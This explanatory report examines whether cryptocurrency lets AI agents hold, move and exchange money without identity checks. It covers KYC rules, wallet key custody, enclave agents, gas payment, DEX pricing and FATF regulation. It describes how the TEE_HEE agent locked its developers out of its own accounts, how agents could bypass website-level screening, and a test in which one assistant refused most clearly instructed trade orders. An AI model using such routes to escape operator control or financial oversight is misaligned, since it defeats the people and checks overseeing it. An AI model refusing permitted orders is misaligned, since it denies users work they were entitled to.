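# How far cryptocurrency lets software hold and move money without identity checks

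## Identity checks, blockchains and the argument to be tested

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people hold and spend through a blockchain, a shared public record, instead of through a bank's books. Banks and payment firms in most countries must identify customers before opening accounts. Cryptocurrency has no such step, so any program can create, in a fraction of a second, the means to receive and send it. Since 2024 developers have been connecting these means to AI agents, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes as software that carries out tasks by itself to reach a goal a person has set. Some company heads and researchers conclude that cryptocurrency lets software take part in the economy on its own account. The strongest version of their claim, software-only economic agency, is that a program could obtain, hold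 and spend value by its own decisions, without a person having to approve, fund or maintain it.

### Who must check whom

Financial firms must establish who their customers are, a process known as KYC, or "know your customer". In the United States, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, street address and identification number before opening an account. Americans must give a taxpayer number, while foreigners may give a passport number and the country that issued it. A company gives its principal place of business and its identification number, and the bank may ask to see certified articles of incorporation, a business licence, a partnership agreement or a trust instrument.

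The bank must also verify these details within a reasonable time, either from documents or by comparing them with a credit agency's records or a public database, until it can reasonably believe that it knows the customer's true identity. It must check the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. For cases where verification fails, the bank's written procedures must specify when to refuse an account, close an existing one or file a report of suspicious activity.

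Every item on this form presupposes a human being or a legal entity. Software is neither, so even a lenient bank would have nothing to write down. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, calls the barrier "insurmountable" for autonomous agents. In Xu's view, a shell company or a trust would not remove it, because the directors or beneficiaries would still be people.

Software can still operate a bank account. In 2026 the American firm Meow Technologies began letting AI agents open business bank accounts, issue cards and send payments for users, as The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reported. According to Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent*, the agent helps the user complete the identity checks. The legal account holder is the person or verified company, not the agent, even according to *Meow Lets AI Agents Open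 and Run Bank Accounts*, a page by the investor Archetype, which has an incentive to promote the product. So a bank cannot accept software with no identified person or company behind it.

The duty to check identities falls on firms such as banks, card networks and exchanges because a regulator can license them, inspect their files and punish them. A banknote carries no owner's name, and nobody checks the identity of a person who hands a friend twenty dollars. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post by a member of the Bank of England's payments staff, explains that regulating firms works because payments are concentrated in a small number of institutions that can observe and block them. Enforcement need not be perfect, as long as enough payments pass through those institutions to make unwanted conduct difficult.

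The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, has applied the same design to cryptocurrency. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that FATF standards generally place obligations on intermediaries and not on individuals, with sanctions as one exception. The United States draws a similar line. In 2013, guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau separated ordinary users of virtual currency from the businesses that exchange or administer it, and classed only the businesses as money transmitters (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

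This leaves what FATF (2026), in its July update on virtual assets, calls a "structural gap", because no responsible firm takes part in direct transfers between users. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers, 58 rated it high. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions reported that they collect and assess figures on the volume of these transfers.

### The parts of a blockchain payment

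A blockchain is a record of transactions and balances shared by many computers. Each computer, or node, can hold a copy, and all nodes use the same rules to determine which new transactions to accept next. Allen and colleagues list among a blockchain's characteristic features that payments are irreversible and that anyone can create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Such a system is usually called permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the technical rules can take part without approval.

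Value on a blockchain is held at an address, a string of characters that works like an account number. A private key, which is a secret number, authorises payments from that address. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a program can create both itself, on its own machine and even offline. It draws a random whole number of up to 78 digits as the private key, derives a public key from it by a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and condenses the public key into a 40-character address. No registry issues addresses, and there are so many possible keys that two users will in practice never draw the same one.

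A wallet is the software or device that keeps private keys and signs payments with them. In a self-custodied wallet, which regulators call an "unhosted wallet", the user holds the key. In a hosted wallet, a firm holds the key, or the power to use it, for the user.

A sender pays a fee, called gas, to have a transaction included in the blockchain. The fee depends on how much computing the transaction causes, which varies because a transaction can call a smart contract as well as move a balance. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it.

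Most stablecoins are smart contracts of this sort. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. In most cases a company issues it, taking in dollars, holding cash or government bonds in reserve and creating the same number of tokens. The contract records how many tokens each holder has. FATF puts the total value of stablecoins at 316 billion dollars in October 2025, with 95 per cent backed by ordinary currency. Issuers check customers who buy or redeem tokens directly from them, typically exchanges and institutions, but a later holder who keeps the tokens in an unhosted wallet may never be checked.

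Regulators call a business that exchanges, transfers or keeps crypto assets for others a virtual asset service provider, or VASP. FATF wants every country to license or register these businesses and supervise them. The maker of a wallet app is not a VASP if the app only lets users hold their own keys. An on-ramp is a service that converts ordinary money into crypto assets, and an off-ramp converts them back. Most people encounter identity checks at these ramps. Under the travel rule, a VASP must also send the names of the payer and payee with a transfer.

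### Twenty dollars from one wallet to another

Suppose a program holds 50 dollars in USDC, the stablecoin of the American company Circle, in a self-custodied wallet on Ethereum, and has to pay 20 dollars to another program. The wallet software writes a message addressed to the USDC contract, containing an instruction to transfer, the payee's address, the amount (20,000,000, since the contract counts in millionths of a dollar), a serial number that prevents anyone from replaying the message, and the highest fee the sender will pay. The software then uses the private key to sign the message, and sends the message and signature to any node on the network.

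The node needs no further information about the sender. It can calculate from the message and signature which address's key signed the message, without learning the key. It also checks that the serial number is the next one due and that the address holds enough ether, Ethereum's own token, to pay for gas. Within seconds or minutes, one of the computers that assemble new blocks of transactions includes the message in a block, and every node runs the contract. The contract checks that the payer's balance covers the amount and that neither address is on Circle's list of blocked addresses. It then subtracts 20 dollars from the payer's entry in its table and adds 20 to the payee's. The payee does nothing and need not be online, and its address may have been created only a minute earlier.

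The permanent record then shows two addresses, an amount, a time and a fee. It has no field for a name, and nobody had to give one at any step. If the same 20 dollars had gone by bank transfer, both names would have been on file before the payment began, because banks check identity when they open an account, a step that blockchains don't have.

A transfer like this uses roughly 50,000 units of gas. If a unit costs one billionth of an ether, and an ether trades at 3,000 dollars, the fee is 50,000 × 0.000000001 × 3,000 dollars, or 15 cents. Networks that bundle many payments before settling them on a main blockchain reduce this to fractions of a cent, as Xu points out, whereas card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage. Before the program can spend any of its dollars, it must own some ether or find someone to pay the gas for it. Tracing where that ether and the program's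 50 dollars came from leads back towards the ramps.

### The argument in five premises

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the American exchange Coinbase, gave the argument its best-known form in March 2026, when he wrote that AI agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet", as Asianet Newsable reported. According to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026), he reasoned that agents cannot satisfy the identity rules, while a private key is enough to make a wallet. Coinbase had launched a wallet product for agents the month before, so he was also describing a market it sold to. Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?*, a paper from a federally chartered crypto bank, starts from the same two facts but uses them to promote a bank that stands behind the agent.

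Xu goes further than either. Xu argues that because anyone who generates a pair of keys can sign transactions and take part, agents no longer need humans to open accounts, sign contracts or process payments, and can become economic peers of people.

1. A program can hold value under a private key without anyone having identified the key's holder.
2. It can move that value, and exchange it for other assets, without an intermediary that checks identity.
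3. No one can freeze the value or trace it to a person.
4. Value can come in, and the program can turn it into what it needs, without passing through a firm that checks identity.
5. The program decides, and not a person behind it.

Therefore identity checks do not bind software.

The conclusion in this form needs all five. If a program can hold and move tokens that nobody can freeze, but can get them only from an exchange that knows its customers, identity checks still apply at the exchange, and the money starts with an identified person or company. If everything on the blockchain works as claimed but a person gives the orders, that person has used a computer to avoid an identity check. This is a familiar kind of problem for the police and the courts, and the software is not acting on its own.

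Any of the premises may also hold only in part, such as for some tokens, small amounts or short periods. The payment above is strong evidence that a program can hold value with nobody identified, since it needs only a key. The payment doesn't show whether anyone else also holds that key. Xu, who wants agents to be independent, writes that today they rely on a human who has the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

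Direct transfers need no intermediary, which is what FATF complains of. Exchanging one token for another requires something more, such as a decentralized exchange (DEX), a set of smart contracts that swaps tokens without a firm holding the customer's money. FATF's standards apply to a DEX if someone controls it in practice, but not if it is truly decentralized, so they may cover some exchanges and not others.

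The claim that no one can freeze or trace the value combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. In the example, Circle could have stopped the payment by adding either address to its blocklist, and anyone can read the record of it. Bitcoin has no issuer who could block an address, but its record is just as public.

Denton doubts that value can come in and go out without identity checks. He accepts that agents could hold wallets and pay under pseudonyms, outside the conventional system. But he argues that most economic activity that matters, such as procurement and hiring, still depends on regulated finance, and that the ramps between cryptocurrency and conventional money remain points of control. Xu replies that agents could earn tokens and spend them directly on computing power and electricity from decentralised suppliers. Xu is proposing an economy that has not yet been fully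 built, and how much of it already exists is a question of fact.

Allen and colleagues think that people who talk of autonomous wallets confuse two ideas. A wallet lets an agent trade without a human approving each step, which they call automation, but an agent could also do this through ordinary financial firms. The wallet does not make the agent more intelligent or stop the operator from switching off the server. Xu, who argues the other side, grants that machines have no drive of their own and that someone else must specify their goals. If so, the premise that the program decides can mean at most that it chooses how to pursue an aim a person gave it, and the conclusion about identity checks would have to rest on that narrower sense.

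## Holding value: who controls a wallet's key

A program can do all the arithmetic needed to create a cryptocurrency address by itself, and anyone can pay that address. The premise that a program can hold value with nobody identified rests on this.

### From a random number to an address

Ethereum and Bitcoin wallet software generates a private key by drawing 256 random bits and treating them as a whole number, *k*. In the extremely rare case that *k* is not between 1 and a fixed limit of about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, the software draws again.

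The public key comes from *k* by a kind of multiplication on a curve. Both blockchains use the curve y² = x³ + 7, where x and y must be whole numbers and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed 78-digit prime, much as hours wrap round at 12. A fixed rule combines two points on the curve into another point on it. Everyone starts from the same standard point, G, and the public key K is what results from combining *k* copies of it:

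K = k × G = G + G + … + G (k terms)

Doubling makes this quick. To find 13 × G, the software doubles G three times to get 2G, 4G and 8G, then adds 8G + 4G + G. A 256-bit key takes at most 255 doublings and 255 additions, which a laptop can finish in about a thousandth of a second. No such shortcut exists for getting from K back to *k*. The best general method for an ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion steps a second.

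To get the address, the software feeds K's two coordinates into a hash function, which scrambles any input into an output of fixed length. On Ethereum, it keeps only the last 160 bits of that output, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ addresses, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. If people and programs have made N addresses, the chance that any two are the same is roughly N² ÷ 2¹⁶¹, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ for a trillion addresses.

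This is why Ethereum needs no registry to assign addresses, whereas a bank has to assign account numbers centrally. An address needs no activation either, since the network accepts payments to any of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses. A program can make a thousand addresses offline and use only one, and nobody else will know that the others have an owner.

PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes a wallet as a key pair that "exists independently of human identity". This is correct, but the key isn't tied to the program either. Whoever possesses a key controls the assets, as Amazon's cloud business AWS puts it, and a single leak can cause an immediate and irreversible loss. A valid signature proves that the signer knew the private key, but not that nobody else knows it or that the signer was a program rather than a person.

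### Three questions about control

Saying that a program holds money doesn't specify who else can sign a payment from the address, who can prevent the program from getting a signature, or whom a court or regulator could order to do either. A stablecoin issuer's blocklist is separate from control of the key, because it stops payments that someone has already signed.

### A key file on a rented server

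In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents a server, installs a program that calls a language model, and saves the private key in a file on the same server. The program can then sign transactions, but so can the developer or a thief who breaks in and copies the file. The hosting company, which has physical access to the machine, could also read the disk. Encrypting the file helps only partly, because the program must decrypt the key in memory whenever it signs.

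The hosting company can stop the program by switching off the server, and the developer can stop it by deleting the software. If the program relies on a commercial model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the model company can also halt it at once by banning the account, a power that *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls a kill switch. Running a model with downloadable weights on the developer's own machine removes that dependence. But stopping the program doesn't secure the money if the developer kept a copy of the key, because the copy works from any other computer.

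A court trying to recover the money would therefore look for the developer. No name was recorded when the wallet was created, but the hosting company usually has payment details for whoever rents the server. The company's records don't show which addresses the program uses, so an investigator would first have to connect the wallet to the server.

Outsiders can't tell whether the program or the developer moved the money. In *setting your pet rock free*, the AI company Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. A developer can promise to forget the key, but nobody can check the promise, and people can't forget on purpose. Nous Research thought the chatbot Truth Terminal had this problem because its operator had to post its messages by hand.

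### Wallets that firms run for agents

Leaving a key in a file is risky, and several firms now offer to keep it away from the agent. The agent requests a signature from the firm's system, which checks the request against rules the customer has set. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives the example of Turnkey, whose rules can limit the size and frequency of payments and restrict them to approved recipients. An attacker who tricks the agent can't get the key from it, but may still get it to make a payment within the rules.

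Some firms protect the key by splitting it among separate parties, who can sign together without any of them having the whole key. Circle uses this method, called multi-party computation, for two of its three types of wallet. Circle says it cannot move money from its agent wallets without the user's involvement, although it screens every transfer for sanctions before sending it to the blockchain.

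Coinbase also used split keys at first but, according to its *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, then moved to a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's administrator can't read what happens inside. Coinbase rents its enclaves from AWS and explains in *Security* that they have no permanent storage, login or outside network connection. The keys exist unencrypted only inside the enclaves, and Coinbase says it cannot see them.

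Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. The agent or its user enters an email address, Coinbase emails a six-digit code, and whoever enters the code gets a wallet tied to that address. The agent can then request payments without ever seeing the key. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) lists a cap on spending per session, a limit on each transaction and automatic screening that blocks high-risk payments. Coinbase also checks every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks forbidden ones before they reach the blockchain.

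Whoever can read the mailbox can therefore sign. Coinbase's *authenticate wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, tells an agent with email access to sign in by itself, and any other agent to ask its user for an address and the code. Circle has a similar system, with sessions that last seven days, and warns that a user who gives an agent access to the inbox also lets it perform every wallet operation. In both systems, the mailbox's owner can usually do whatever the agent can.

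Reppel and Nickerson call the wallets "non-custodial", which is fair in one sense, because Coinbase says it can't sign without the user. But each signature request goes through Coinbase, which can refuse it on its own or on the order of a US court or the Treasury. The user also relies on Coinbase for the software that runs in the enclave. If a firm lets users export the key, its control ends once they do. Coinbase allows this for wallets that developers build into consumer apps, and an exported key can sign on any computer without Coinbase's screening.

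### Which Coinbase products require a name

Coinbase offers agents access to money in two ways, and only one requires an identified customer. To open an Agentic Wallet, an agent needs an email address and the code sent to it. A developer who wants to create wallets from a server needs a free account and a project, and Coinbase states that "business verification is not required" unless the developer connects a Coinbase Business account. An email address shows only that someone controls a mailbox, and an American bank must establish far more than that about a customer.

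Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, connects an AI system to a customer's existing Coinbase account, according to Coinbase. The money is a balance at a regulated exchange, which must identify its customers, and the agent has no key to it. In the regulators' terms, this is a hosted wallet with an additional user.

Coinbase lets the customer restrict that additional user, the agent, to a separate portfolio, choose which tools it may use and revoke its access at any time. No tool can withdraw money from the account, except for payments of up to 5 dollars each to a chosen list of data providers. The customer can also limit the value of each order and of all orders over 24 hours, and a limit of zero pauses the agent's orders. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers, so the agent cannot override them. But orders have no cap unless the customer sets one, and the limits don't apply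 to closing a position or converting one currency into another.

Coinbase introduced these limits on 11 November 2026, along with a loss threshold that halts the agent until the customer turns trading back on, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026). The ChatGPT plugin, released six days later, requires the customer to approve each order, while a separate connection lets agents trade without approval. The AI model can also delay or refuse an order. When Coinbase tested clear instructions to place an order, ChatGPT placed it in one turn, Claude on the web first asked for confirmation, and Claude's desktop app refused most orders.

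### Limited rights from a smart contract

A smart contract can also enforce limits without a firm's server. The money is then held at the contract's address, which has no private key, and the contract's code determines whose signatures it accepts. The owner can register a second key for a program, with narrower rights than the owner's key. Sacra's *Agentic Wallets for Machine Payments* describes a version from the software company Alchemy that lets the owner set the second key's expiry time, the contracts it may use and the maximum it may spend.

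Suppose a contract holds 5,000 USDC, and the owner lets a program pay one data supplier up to 50 USDC a day for 30 days. The program makes its own key pair and gives the owner only the address. To pay, it signs an instruction and sends it to the contract. The contract releases the money only if the signature matches the registered address, the 30 days have not passed, the payee is the supplier, and the payment would not take the day's total above 50 USDC. The program can spend at most 1,500 USDC over the 30 days, and a thief who stole its key could only pay the owner's supplier.

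The program can sign only for these payments, while the owner can sign for anything and can cancel the program's key with a single transaction. A court could order the owner to cancel the key if it could find the owner, but there may be no company it could order to do so. A contract's rules change only in the ways its code allows, and every node on the network applies them, whereas Coinbase could change the rules on its own servers at any time.

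The owner in this arrangement need not be an identified person, or a person at all. Someone could deploy a contract that accepts only the program's key and has no other owner. That would remove the owner's power to cancel, but the limits would lose their purpose, and control would again depend on who else has a copy of the program's key.

### A key that no person has seen

In Coinbase's system, the agent runs outside the enclave, and anyone with the right login can request a signature. Some developers have instead put the agent inside the enclave with the key. If that enclave also accepts no signing requests from outside, the developer cannot use the key.

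Nous Research and a team from Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum, tried this with an agent called TEE_HEE, which began posting on X on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. The program ran in an enclave on an Intel processor. Giving it exclusive control of a wallet was simple, because it generated the private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. Its X account took more work, because the developers had set it up and knew the password. The program changed the password to one it had generated itself, did the same for the linked email account, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions that could have let the developers back in. It then posted every 30 minutes.

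The processor produced a certificate, called a remote attestation, so that outsiders could check this. It contained the name of the X account and a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and its signature traced back to Intel. Anyone could build the software from the published source code and compare fingerprints. This is much better evidence than a developer's promise, because it shows which program had the key and that the program had no instruction to reveal it.

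There is a commercial reason to want such evidence. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed agents of this kind, and one said that investors trust them because no human holds the keys, since a human who did could sell everything. Another, whose agent ran entirely in an enclave, said that not even the developer had access to its email or X account. The same person described several ways to control updates to such an agent, including a single key, a group of keys and a vote by an organisation's members. Whoever controls updates can replace the program that uses the wallet's key, and so can spend the money without seeing the key.

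Nous Research acknowledged that TEE_HEE still depended on others. After seven days, the program gave its account credentials to the developers so they could recover the accounts. The language model ran outside the enclave, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to AI models. Anyone able to alter the model's answers could have changed what the agent did with its accounts without changing the certificate.

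The certificate also requires trust in Intel, because it is only as reliable as the company's signing keys and processor design. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, in some cases by attaching equipment to a machine in their possession. Because the host has the machine, it matters more than the design suggests. Hu and colleagues note that "trustless" systems often only move trust to code, hardware or governance.

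Even a perfect enclave can't stop the host from turning it off. TEE_HEE ran on a single machine, and its developers could, in their words, "simply pull the power plug". If the key exists only in that machine's memory, cutting the power leaves the money at its address permanently, because neither the developers nor the program can sign for it. An encrypted copy stored elsewhere avoids this, but someone has to keep it and decide which program may open it. A court could order a developer with a key file to hand over the money, but if the only key is in an enclave's memory, having the machine shut down would recover nothing.

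An agent could also run on a network of many hosts. Hu and colleagues describe Phala, which runs programs in enclaves on volunteers' machines so that no single host can read or change the program. Each host still expects payment, and a developer who pays them can stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cover their own costs as an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers.

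### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 holds for the key file, the smart-contract wallet and the enclave, because a program can use any of them to receive and keep tokens before anyone has established who is behind it. It also holds for Coinbase's Agentic Wallets when they are opened, although a regulated company has an email address on file and can refuse to sign. It fails for Coinbase for Agents, where the program works inside an identified customer's account.

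The claim that the program alone holds the value is much harder to support. In the first three arrangements, a developer, a mailbox owner or a contract's owner can normally spend the same money. TEE_HEE came closest to sole control. Its key was protected from people who might take it, but its developers could still end the program at any time.

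## Moving and exchanging value without an intermediary

A key is useful to a program only if the program can spend the tokens it controls. Premise 2 is that a program can send its tokens and swap them for others without going through anyone who checks identity. To send tokens, it needs only the payee's address. A swap requires someone to have already supplied the other token, and the amount supplied limits how much the program can get.

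### From signature to final payment

After the program signs the 20-dollar payment described earlier, several parties handle it before it is permanently recorded. None of them is a bank, but each could in principle delay the payment.

The program signs each transaction on its own machine. After that, nobody can change the amount or the payee without invalidating the signature. Until the transaction enters a block, the program can replace it with another that has the same serial number and a higher fee.

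The program then sends the message to a node. Running a node takes a good computer and a large disk, so most developers use a company that runs nodes for others. The company may require an account, and it sees the IP address that each request comes from. If it refuses a message, the program can send it to any other node. The first node checks the message and passes it to the nodes it is connected to, and within seconds thousands of nodes hold it in a public pool of pending transactions.

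Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. The protocol randomly picks a validator, someone who has deposited at least 32 ether as security for good behaviour, to propose each block. Most validators take a ready-made block from a specialist builder, who fills it with the transactions that pay best. A builder or validator can leave a transaction out, but the next one can include it, so if only a few refuse it, it is just delayed. Builders and validators don't ask who the sender is, and the law mostly doesn't require them to. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) explains that FATF standards generally do not apply to this settlement layer unless the people operating it also provide services such as exchange or custody.

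A new block can still be reversed, because the network can briefly disagree about which block came last. Ethereum's validators settle this by voting on checkpoints, one for every 32 blocks. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all deposits have backed it and then the next one, which usually takes about 15 minutes. To reverse it, validators with at least a third of all deposits would have to break the voting rules, and the protocol would destroy their deposits. Bitcoin has no such vote, but a payment gets harder to undo with each new block, roughly one every ten minutes, and cautious recipients wait for six blocks.

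The payee chooses how long to wait. A program that sells weather data for 20 cents can deliver after one block, while an exchange crediting a million dollars would wait for finality. A finalized payment has no equivalent of a card dispute, so a program that pays a fraudster can recover the money only if the fraudster returns it or an issuer or court steps in.

The cheaper networks that bundle payments before settling them on Ethereum are less open than Ethereum itself. Many of them rely on a single computer, the sequencer, to order all transactions. When Coinbase launched one such network, Base, in 2023, it ran the only sequencer. If the sequencer leaves out a user's transaction, the user can submit it through Ethereum instead, and Base's rules then force it in after up to about 12 hours. Most of the tiny payments that developers want agents to make would be uneconomic on Ethereum, so in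 practice they may well depend on a company's computer, even though the company doesn't ask users for their names.

### Who pays the gas

The sender normally pays the fee in the network's own token. On Ethereum, the fee consists of a base fee, which the protocol sets and destroys, and a tip for the validator. The base fee can rise or fall by up to 12.5 per cent from one block to the next, depending on how full the last block was. The examples below use a price of 2,000 dollars per ether, at which the earlier 15-cent transfer would cost 10 cents.

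The sender also pays a fee when a transaction fails. If a program tries to send more USDC than it has, the contract undoes the transfer, but the sender doesn't get the fee back because the network's computers have already done the work. A badly written agent that keeps retrying can use up its ether without transferring any USDC.

An address that holds 50 USDC but no ether can't send the USDC in an ordinary transfer, because the gas fee must be paid in ether. The USDC contract also accepts transfers authorised by a signature. The program controlling the address signs an authorisation that specifies the payee, the amount, the period in which it is valid and a random number that prevents reuse. Someone else then submits the authorisation and pays the gas. That person can't change the payee or increase the amount, because the signature would no longer match. The payee often has a reason to submit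 it, since a seller who is owed 20 dollars can collect the money by spending 10 cents on gas.

A firm that sponsors a program's transaction fees (gas) can attach conditions and may require an account. If the firm withdraws, the program still has its money but needs a new sponsor or some ether. The first ether sent to a new address can also help identify the address's owner, which is why FATF (2026) lists services that obscure who funded the gas among the terrorist financing concerns in its July update on virtual assets.

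### How a formula prices a swap

An ordinary exchange keeps a list of buyers' and sellers' offers, matches them, and holds the customers' money while it does so. The most common kind of DEX replaces the list with a pool, a smart contract that owns a stock of two tokens and trades one for the other at a price it calculates from the two stocks. Uniswap, which started on Ethereum in 2018, made the simplest rule popular:

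x × y = k

Here x is the amount of one token in the pool, y the amount of the other, and k a constant. A trader may take out some of one token only by putting in enough of the other to keep the product from falling below k. With a fee of 0.3 per cent, the contract counts only 99.7 per cent of what the trader pays. If the trader pays an amount a of the first token, the amount received of the second is

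y × 0.997a ÷ (x + 0.997a)

Suppose a program spends 10,000 USDC to buy ether (ETH) from a pool that holds 1,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH. The program receives 500 × 9,970 ÷ 1,009,970, or about 4.94 ETH. If the pool held only 50,000 USDC and 25 ETH, the program would receive 25 × 9,970 ÷ 59,970, or about 4.16 ETH.

Both pools start at 2,000 USDC per ETH because each holds 2,000 USDC for every ETH. The program pays an average of 2,026 USDC per ETH in the large pool and 2,406 in the small one. Part of the increase over the starting price is a 30-dollar fee, which is the same in both pools. The rest comes from the program's own buying, which adds USDC to the pool and removes ETH, raising the price as the trade proceeds. By the end, the price is about 2,040 in the large pool and about 2,879 in the small one.

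The table shows the result for four trade sizes. The shortfall is the difference between what the program paid and what its ETH would be worth at the starting price of 2,000.

| USDC paid | ETH from the large pool | Shortfall | ETH from the small pool | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04985 | 0.3% | 0.04975 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.498 | 0.4% | 0.489 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 1.3% | 4.16 | 16.9% |
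| 50,000 | 23.74 | 5.0% | 12.48 | 50.1% |

Before fees, a trade falls short of the pool's starting price by the fraction a ÷ (x + a), where a is the amount paid in and x is the pool's existing stock of that token. In a pool holding 50,000 dollars of the token, an agent spending 100 dollars on gas loses about 0.2 percent, so its choice of pool matters little. An agent trading 50,000 dollars in the same pool loses half the value of its trade.

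The formula does not use prices from other exchanges, so the pool's price returns to the market level only when other traders move it. When the small pool's price is 2,879 and ETH costs 2,000 on other exchanges, anyone can profit by buying ETH there and selling it to the pool, until the pool's price is back near 2,000. A program can therefore get more ETH by splitting its purchase and waiting between swaps. If it made ten swaps of 1,000 USDC, and other traders restored the pool's original stocks after each, it would receive about 4.89 ETH instead of 4.16, but would pay gas ten times. This works only for a token that also trades elsewhere.

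### Making the swap

To carry out the swap, the program authorises the exchange's contract to take USDC from its balance, then calls the contract with the amount to swap and the minimum ETH it will accept. Payment and delivery happen in a single transaction, so if the contract cannot deliver the minimum, the whole transaction fails and the USDC stays in the program's balance. No firm holds the program's money during the trade, but the program still depends on the contract's code. If the authorisation has no limit, a faulty or malicious contract can take all of the program's USDC.

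The minimum matters because waiting transactions are public. Suppose the program sends its 10,000 USDC to the large pool with a minimum of 4.80 ETH. Another trader who sees this can buy ETH with 14,000 USDC just before the program's swap, which pushes up the price, and sell it just after. The program then gets 4.80 ETH instead of 4.94, and the other trader makes about 190 dollars before gas. Traders call this a sandwich attack. A minimum of 4.93 would have limited the program's loss to 0.01 ETH, but then a small, ordinary move in the price would make the swap fail. The program could also send its transaction privately to a block builder, but it would then rely on the builder not to exploit the information.

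### Open access and thin markets

No one asked the program for a name, a licence or a reason during this procedure. A program could also create a pool for any pair of tokens, or add tokens to an existing pool and collect a share of the fees, because both are open to anyone. FATF points out that these depositors can stay pseudonymous too.

Open access does not guarantee that anyone will put up money on the other side of a trade. Suppose a program owns 1,000,000 units of a little-known token, and the only pool holds 1,000,000 units of that token and 50,000 USDC. At the last price of 5 cents, the program's holding is worth 50,000 dollars on paper, but selling all of it brings in only about 24,960. A program with ten times as many tokens has a paper value of 500,000 dollars and can sell them for about 45,440. However many tokens a program owns, it can never get more than the 50,000 USDC in the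 pool, so a headline figure for the memecoins in an AI-linked wallet may be far more than they could be sold for.

Depositors can usually withdraw their tokens as well, which can eliminate the market. The US case against the makers of the SafeMoon token, which FATF summarises, involved such withdrawals. The token reached a market value above 9 billion dollars and had more than two million investors. Its makers had told them that the pool's money was locked, but three insiders had secretly kept the claims on it. They withdrew tens of trillions of tokens in early 2021 and made over 7 million dollars. A program that checked only the price would not have detected this risk.

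Newer pools let depositors concentrate their money in a range around the current price, so 50,000 dollars can absorb trades as well as a much larger pool could. The advantage disappears once the price leaves that range. The total deposited in a pool no longer reliably indicates how much a program could sell, so careful software simulates the swap before signing it.

A pool is also limited to exchanging tokens recorded on its own blockchain. To bring value from another blockchain, the program needs a bridge, a system that typically locks a token on one chain and issues a substitute on the other. A person or program must confirm that the first token is locked, and this step has proved vulnerable. In April 2026 an attacker took about $292 million from the KelpDAO project because its bridge relied on a single verifier. FATF's report attributes the theft to North Korea. Pools also don't contain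 dollars in a bank account, so "exchange" in premise 2 can only mean exchange for other tokens.

### The contract and the website in front of it

People rarely call a smart contract directly. They connect their wallet to a website or app and press a button, and the software writes the call for them. FATF refers to the contracts as the protocol layer and the websites and apps as the application layer, and notes that different people may run the two layers.

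The website's operator can do much of the screening a bank does. It can block visitors from certain countries, check wallet addresses against sanctions lists or risk scores bought from an analytics firm, and refuse to prepare the transaction. But the contract will still execute the same swap for the same address if the call reaches it by another route. Most people can't write the call themselves, so the website is a real barrier for them. Programs routinely write such calls, so screening at the website restricts people more than it restricts software.

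But developers often give up that advantage by having the agent trade through a company's service instead of writing its own calls. For example, an agent that uses Coinbase's Agentic Wallets is subject to Coinbase's screening whether or not the DEX's website has any.

Contracts can also check users themselves. A working group set up by two French financial authorities described in 2025 how a contract could block addresses on a regularly updated list, or admit only users with cryptographic proof that someone has already verified their identity. Bermuda has licensed an exchange of this general type, DerivaDex Bermuda 1, for up to 1,000 active users. The company doesn't hold its clients' funds, but an outside contractor verifies their identity documents and addresses and matches their faces, a check no program could pass on its own behalf. Today's pools are therefore open because their designers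 chose to make them so. FATF wants governments to require centralised arrangements to build in such checks, and to encourage decentralised ones to do so.

Governments disagree about a website operator's legal duties. According to FATF, some regulate an operator who "arranges" a crypto service for users, even if the operator doesn't control the smart contracts. In Japan, a working group of the government's financial advisory council reported in December 2025 that companies may need to identify their customers if their apps connect residents to a decentralized exchange. The group thought that writing and deploying the exchange's contracts might fall outside current law.

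### Control or sufficient influence

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, covers exchanges, lending and other financial services that run on smart contracts. FATF defines a VASP as a "natural or legal person" who carries on one of the listed activities as a business for somebody else. Software is neither, so a FATF country cannot license a smart contract, and FATF states that a DeFi application is not a VASP and that its standards do not apply to the underlying technology. The standards do apply to people who have "control or sufficient influence" over what FATF calls the arrangement, meaning the contracts and the people and organisations that keep them running.

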